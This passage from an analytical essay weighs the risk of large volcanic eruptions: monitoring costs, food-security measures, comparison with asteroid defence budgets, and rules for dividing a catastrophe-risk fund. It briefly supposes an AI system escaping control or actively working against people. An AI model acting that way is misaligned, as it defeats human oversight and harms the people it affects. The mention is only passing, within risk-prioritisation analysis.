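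Evacuation has the best record of any measure. By a conservative estimate, monitoring, warnings and evacuations saved at least 50,000 lives over the past century. But the largest evacuations moved tens or hundreds of thousands of people, and some Indonesian and Philippine volcanoes capable of a VEI 7 eruption have more than 20 million people living within 100 kilometres. Officials might have to keep those people away for months on uncertain evidence. Evacuation also doesn't help people on other continents who go hungry after an eruption.

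The cheapest measures against distant famine are agreements and plans, such as the emergency trade rules that Jehn proposes. A few such agreements already exist. In 2022 the members of the World Trade Organization agreed not to restrict exports of food that the World Food Programme buys for humanitarian aid. Thirteen Asian countries have pledged 787,000 tonnes of rice to a shared emergency reserve, enough to feed their populations for about a day. But a government whose own voters are short of rice has a strong reason to break such promises.

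Storing enough food for everyone would cost far more. Half a kilogram of grain a day for each person comes to 1.5 billion tonnes a year, or about $375 billion at $250 a tonne, not including the cost of warehouses. Buying it quickly would raise prices and make poor people hungry now. Farmers feed roughly a billion tonnes of grain a year to animals, so a plan to redirect that grain to people could meet much of the same need without extra stocks. The plan would have to cover milling, transport and the slaughter of herds, and it would provide less food if the feed crops failed too.

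Jehn's pilot projects would test foods that need little sunlight or no fertiliser, such as mushrooms, sugar from wood fibre, and protein from bacteria that live on natural gas. After cooling of 1 °C, farmers could mostly manage by planting hardier crops, so these foods matter more after a super-eruption or a nuclear war. Companies already make some of them on a small scale. Nobody knows how fast factories could expand in a crisis, or whether the people most at risk could afford the food. Pilot plants could answer at least the first question.

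Stopping the eruption itself is much more speculative. Cassidy and Mani point out that geothermal drillers have already bored into magma with little damage, and researchers planned to drill into a magma pocket at Krafla, in Iceland, to study it. Cooling a reservoir would be much harder. The smallest super-eruption ejects 10¹⁵ kilograms of magma, and solidifying that much would mean removing about 3 × 10²⁰ joules of heat. At 10 gigawatts, roughly the heat output of three large nuclear reactors, that would take nearly a thousand years. Venting the pressure might be quicker but could set off the eruption, and delaying an eruption could make it larger.

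Engineers might counter the sulfate by making its droplets clump together and fall sooner, or by releasing a gas that warms the planet while they last. They could easily overcorrect, because they would have to rely on models whose estimates of the cooling from the largest eruptions range from 1.5 °C to 12 °C. Laboratory work on the droplets is still worth funding because it would also narrow those estimates.

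### Does monitoring return ten times its cost?

Brocklebank and colleagues are unusual in having tried to price one of these measures. They conclude that the benefits of a worldwide monitoring system are at least ten times its cost. Their calculation goes like this:

- A super-eruption happens once every 45,000 to 714,000 years, the range from Mason and colleagues' 2004 paper.
- It kills 10 per cent of humanity.
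- Each death counts as a loss of $2.22 million. This is the "value of a statistical life", an estimate based on what people will pay to reduce small risks of dying, scaled from the American figure of $9.1 million to the average world income.
- Good warning would halve the deaths, because governments would have time to store food and work out what to plant where.
- Monitoring the whole world to American standards would cost $370 million a year. That is 15 times the American volcano budget for 2014, since the United States has about a fifteenth of the world's land.

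They value the deaths at $1.1 billion to $7.0 billion a year, so halving them would be worth $0.5 billion to $3.5 billion. Dividing by $370 million gives a return of 1.4 to 9.5 times the cost. To bring this above ten, they add rough allowances. Including smaller eruptions would at least double the loss, a higher value of life would double it again, and war and social breakdown might multiply it by ten.

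The published range also does not follow from the paper's inputs. Multiplying a yearly chance of one in 714,000 by a tenth of 7 billion people and by $2.22 million per person gives $2.2 billion a year. A chance of one in 45,000 gives $34 billion, so the return is 3 to 46 times the cost. Rougier and colleagues later estimated that super-eruptions happen once every 17,000 years, which raises the return to about 120 times the cost.

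The death toll and the effect of a warning are harder to defend. The team chose 10 per cent of humanity as a round number between the toll of the 1918 influenza and an old claim that Toba killed 60 per cent. Archaeology no longer supports that claim, and the 5 to 15 °C of cooling that the team assumes is above most recent estimates. Even with instruments in place, a warning would halve the deaths only if volcanologists recognised a super-eruption a year or more ahead, governments believed them, and somebody paid for the stored food, which the $370 million does not cover.

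If a super-eruption killed 2 per cent of humanity on average, and warnings worked this well only one time in ten, the return would fall from 120 to about 2.5. The cost is also out of date. Scaling up the 2026 American budget by land area, a factor of fifteen, gives about $560 million, but land area is a poor guide because volcanoes cluster. The United States has about 170 of the world's roughly 1,350 potentially active volcanoes, and scaling by that share gives $300 million.

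A simpler test leaves out super-eruptions. At $2.22 million a life, a network that costs $300 million to $560 million a year breaks even if it saves 135 to 250 people a year. Past monitoring and evacuation saved at least 500 a year on average, almost all of them from ordinary eruptions. New instruments might save fewer, since observatories already watch many of the deadliest volcanoes, but most eruptions still have no seismometer nearby. So global monitoring is probably worth its cost because it protects people near volcanoes from ordinary eruptions. The tenfold figure for extreme eruptions is a guess that could be far too high or far too low.

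### Volcanoes and asteroids

Cassidy and Mani object that asteroid threats get far more money than large eruptions, which are hundreds of times more likely. Mani and colleagues say an M7 eruption is over a thousand times more likely than the impact of a kilometre-wide asteroid, which happens about once every 700,000 years. Their ratio uses the eruption rate from ice cores, which is also the source of the one-in-six figure. Using the rock record's rate of one M7 eruption every 1,200 years lowers the ratio to about 580.

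A Tambora-sized eruption and the impact of a kilometre-wide asteroid are only loosely matched in harm. Tambora killed perhaps 0.03 per cent of humanity, whereas a kilometre is roughly the size at which NASA thinks an impact might cause a global catastrophe. A super-eruption may be the closer equivalent, and super-eruptions are about 40 times as likely as such an impact. But astronomers have found more than nine-tenths of the asteroids of that size, and none of them is due to hit the Earth this century, so the chance of an unexpected impact is less than a tenth of the historical rate.

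Current budgets show the same imbalance, mostly because of one telescope. NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025) includes $304 million for planetary defence, the work of finding and deflecting dangerous asteroids. Of this, $266 million is for NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope that will look for them. Congress raised the telescope's funding to $300 million (Kiraly, *You just saved NASA's budget*, 2026). For 2027, a congressional committee has proposed $283.7 million, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026).

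| American programme | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEO Surveyor | $300 million enacted | $283.7 million proposed by committee | $37 million projected |
| Other planetary defence | $38 million requested | $41 million projected | $44 million projected |
| Volcano hazards | $37.5 million enacted | $29.5 million requested | – |

Excluding the telescope, NASA's planetary defence costs about the same as the Geological Survey's volcano programme, which could soon shrink by a fifth. The administration also wanted to cut funding for all the Survey's natural-hazards work from $200 million to $137 million. *FY2027 Appropriations Update* (Villafranca, 2026) reports that a House committee recommended $186 million in June, so the cut to volcano work may turn out smaller.

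Europe has also increased its spending on asteroids. *Boost in funding expands Space Safety programme* (ESA, 2025) announces €955 million over three years for the European Space Agency's space-safety work, which covers more than asteroids. One contract, for the Ramses mission to the asteroid Apophis, is worth €81.2 million (ESA, 2026), more than twice the yearly budget of the American volcano programme.

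The NEO Surveyor telescope will look for asteroids and other objects over 140 metres wide. One of them hits the Earth about once every 20,000 years, nearly as often as a super-eruption happens, but devastates only a region. Funding the telescope ahead of work on volcanoes is hard to justify by the size of the harm alone, but astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path decades ahead once they have found it, and engineers have a way to change that path. In 2022 NASA crashed a probe into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by 32 minutes. Astronomers can also largely finish a survey of asteroids, whereas seismometers have to monitor volcanoes indefinitely and cannot stop an eruption.

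Volcanologists could still copy how the asteroid programme grew. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of the objects over 140 metres wide, but for five years the agency spent less than $4 million a year on the search. *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*, from the Planetary Society, describes how spending then reached $150 million a year within a decade, after the White House proposed a fivefold increase in 2010. The asteroid community has a numerical target that Congress can check, and it rehearses a fictional impact with emergency planners every two years. Volcanologists might aim to identify and instrument 90 per cent of the volcanoes that have produced an M7 eruption in the past 60,000 years. Rehearsing a large eruption would cost very little and would show which ministry, if any, expects to handle the resulting food shortage.

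### Lasting risks and passing ones

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes state risks, which last as long as a situation does, from step risks, which come with moving from one situation to another. Many writers now call step risks transition risks. Eruptions are a state risk, since the chance of one is about the same every year. The arrival of AI more capable than people is a transition risk. It might go badly, but if it goes well, much of the danger may be over.

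Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel fit this pattern. The median expert gives a 5 per cent chance that AI, if it progresses rapidly, causes a global catastrophe by 2050 and a 10 per cent chance by 2100. On those figures, an AI safety measure that starts only in 2050 would miss half of the century's risk. A volcanic measure that starts then would miss about a third, because eruptions are as likely in the 2090s as in the 2030s. Delay can also be harder to undo with engineered risks, because nobody can recall a pathogen that has spread, and a rule about testing AI systems is of little use after a dangerous one has escaped control.

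Engineered risks can also be prevented at the source. Forecasters expected company safeguards and compulsory screening of DNA orders to remove most of the extra epidemic risk that AI might bring, though this is opinion rather than measurement. No comparable option exists for eruptions, because nobody can change how often they happen. These are good reasons to address engineered risks first.

Not all engineered risks are temporary. The danger from nuclear weapons lasts as long as the arsenals do, so it is more like volcanic risk, except that governments can make it larger or smaller. Whether the danger from engineered pathogens is temporary or permanent may depend on whether vaccines and screening eventually outpace attackers.

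Bostrom's distinction also bears on whether to slow down a dangerous technology. A delay exposes humanity to natural state risks for longer without whatever protection the technology might bring. On the central estimate, ten more years of eruptions add only about 0.00006 percentage points to the chance of extinction. If the delay lowered the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent estimate for AI to 0.37 per cent, that reduction would be more than 150 times as large as the added risk from eruptions.

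Urgency affects the timing of spending more than the amount. A map of dangerous volcanoes will still be useful in 300 years, so a planner loses little by waiting until the 2030s to make it. Waiting carries some risk, because an M7 eruption has about a 0.8 per cent chance of happening in any ten-year period.

### Preparations that serve several disasters

In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, a 2020 paper, Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg describe three layers of protection. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from reaching a global scale, and resilience keeps some people alive if it does. Extinction requires all three to fail, so the chances multiply:

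chance of extinction = chance it starts × chance it then becomes global × chance it then kills everyone

If each of the three chances is 10 per cent, their product is 0.1 per cent, and halving any one of them halves the product. A planner can therefore work on whichever chance is easiest to halve. The paper concludes that it is usually best to invest significantly in all three layers, because the first improvements to a neglected layer tend to take little effort. The chance of an M8 eruption is fixed at about 0.6 per cent a century, so for eruptions all the effort has to go into response and resilience.

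Unlike most prevention measures, a single response or resilience measure can work against several disasters. Volcanic sulfate, smoke from burning cities and dust from an impact would all dim the sun and threaten harvests on several continents at once.

| Measure | Eruption | Nuclear winter | Large impact | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that keep food trade open | Yes | Partly, if exporters are not at war | Yes | Yes |
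| Plans to turn animal feed into food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little |
| Pilot plants for foods that need little sunlight | Mainly for super-eruptions | Yes | Yes | Little |
| Volcano instruments | Yes | No | No | No |
| Asteroid telescopes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Screening of DNA orders | No | No | No | If engineered |

On the central estimates, nuclear weapons account for nearly six times as many expected deaths as eruptions. If a food plan saved the same fraction of lives in both disasters, counting nuclear war would make the plan nearly seven times as valuable as it would be for eruptions alone. The true multiple is lower, because blast and radiation would kill some people whom no food plan could help, and a war might destroy the ports and factories the plan relies on. Even so, most of the plan's benefit probably comes from nuclear war, and a volcano programme that had to justify the plan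 on eruptions alone would spend too little on it.

Mani and colleagues draw a less direct argument for general resilience from the fossil record. Much of the evidence suggests that animal groups that had become hardier before a mass extinction were often more likely to survive it, although studies disagree. People who cope well with hurricanes and small eruptions may likewise do better in a much worse disaster. Evacuation drills and spare grain stocks are useful most years, which makes them easier to fund than measures that would help only in a once-in-a-millennium event.

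Measures that address several risks at once do least against AI, the danger ranked highest in most of the extinction forecasts. A food reserve might help survivors of an AI catastrophe that resembled a war or a pandemic, but it would not help much if an AI system were actively working against them.

### Why catastrophes cannot be judged one at a time

The usual way to judge a project is to compare its benefit with its cost and go ahead if the benefit is larger. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in their 2015 paper *Averting Catastrophes* that this rule can fail when a society faces several catastrophes. Even if averting each one is worth its cost, averting all of them may not be.

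Take two catastrophes, each of which would permanently lower what people can consume. Suppose people would give up 20 per cent of their consumption for ever to remove either one, and that removing either one costs 17 per cent. Judged separately, both projects pass. Martin and Pindyck's rule is to choose the set of projects with the highest value of

(1 + sum of the B's) ÷ (product of the (1 + K)'s)

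Under a common assumption about how quickly extra consumption loses its value, B is w/(1 − w), where w is the share people would pay, and K is τ/(1 − τ), where τ is the cost. Here B is 0.25 and K is about 0.205. Doing nothing scores 1, averting one catastrophe scores 1.25 ÷ 1.205, or 1.038, and averting both scores 1.5 ÷ 1.452, or 1.033, so the best choice is to avert only one.

The benefits add up but the costs compound, because people who have already given up a sixth of their consumption feel the next sacrifice more. After they pay for the first project, removing the second catastrophe is worth only 16.7 per cent of their remaining consumption but still costs 17 per cent.

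This matters for projects that take a noticeable share of world output, such as rapidly changing the entire energy system. It hardly matters for volcano monitoring. At $560 million a year, a global network would cost about 0.0005 per cent of world output, too little to affect other decisions by making people poorer, so a planner can approve it without first deciding what to do about AI.

The benefits of small projects can still overlap. Suppose a food plan would prevent 40 per cent of the deaths from an eruption and an early warning would prevent 30 per cent. Together they would prevent 58 per cent rather than 70, because the warning can save only people the food plan has not already saved. If the food plan goes ahead anyway to prepare for nuclear winter, the warning would prevent a further 18 per cent of the original deaths, not 30. Two agencies that each assessed only their own project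 would both overstate its benefit.

### Three ways to divide a budget

If the world had a fund of $10 billion a year for eruptions, engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons and AI, the most obvious rule would be to divide it in proportion to the size of each danger. The share for eruptions would then depend almost entirely on which kind of harm the fund's managers care about.

| Harm used for the ranking | Eruptions' share of the central total | Money for eruptions |
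|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 6.8% | $680 million |
| A tenth of humanity killed | 2.8% | $280 million |
| Extinction | 0.13% | $13 million |

The first sum would more than pay for global monitoring, while the last would not cover the present American programme. Proportional funding is also correct only if each doubling of spending removes the same share of any danger's harm. The value of the next dollar is then proportional to the harm divided by the money already spent, so the best division matches the harms. If a doubling removed twice as large a share for eruptions as for the others, eruptions should get twice as much, relative to the rest, as proportional funding would give them. The asteroid programme shows that dangers are not all equally easy to reduce. Giving everything to the top-ranked danger would be worse still, because the central estimates for AI and nuclear weapons are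 too close and too uncertain to justify it.

Giving each risk a minimum budget guards against mistakes in the ranking. Eruptions could move several places if estimates of famine deaths changed, and a minimum keeps experts and instruments in place meanwhile. The first money spent on a risk also tends to achieve the most. But each minimum has to pay for something specific, or agencies will treat it as an entitlement. Minimums for a long list of risks could also use up the fund. For eruptions, a natural minimum is the cost of basic monitoring, which is 3 to 6 per cent of the $10 billion.

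Funding shared measures first makes the ranking matter less, because a food plan, for example, is useful whichever of several disasters happens. Of the three rules, this is the most robust for disasters that threaten harvests. However, agencies tend to neglect measures that belong to none of them, so someone has to be responsible for the plan. Shared measures also work mostly after a disaster has begun, so a fund that spent everything on them would give up the chance to prevent engineered catastrophes, over which it has the most control.

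The rules work better applied in sequence than when one is chosen over the others. A fund could pay first for food-trade rules, feed plans and pilot foods, then for a minimum of monitoring, and divide the rest according to harm and how much each danger can be reduced. Most of the rest would go to engineered risks under any of the three measures of harm. The first two steps should be small. If they grew to several billion dollars a year, managers would need evidence that the later billions still saved lives at a reasonable price, and nobody currently has that evidence.

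Each share of effort also needs a review date, because a successful programme can finish its work. NASA projects that its planetary defence spending will fall by about three-quarters in 2028, once the telescope is built.
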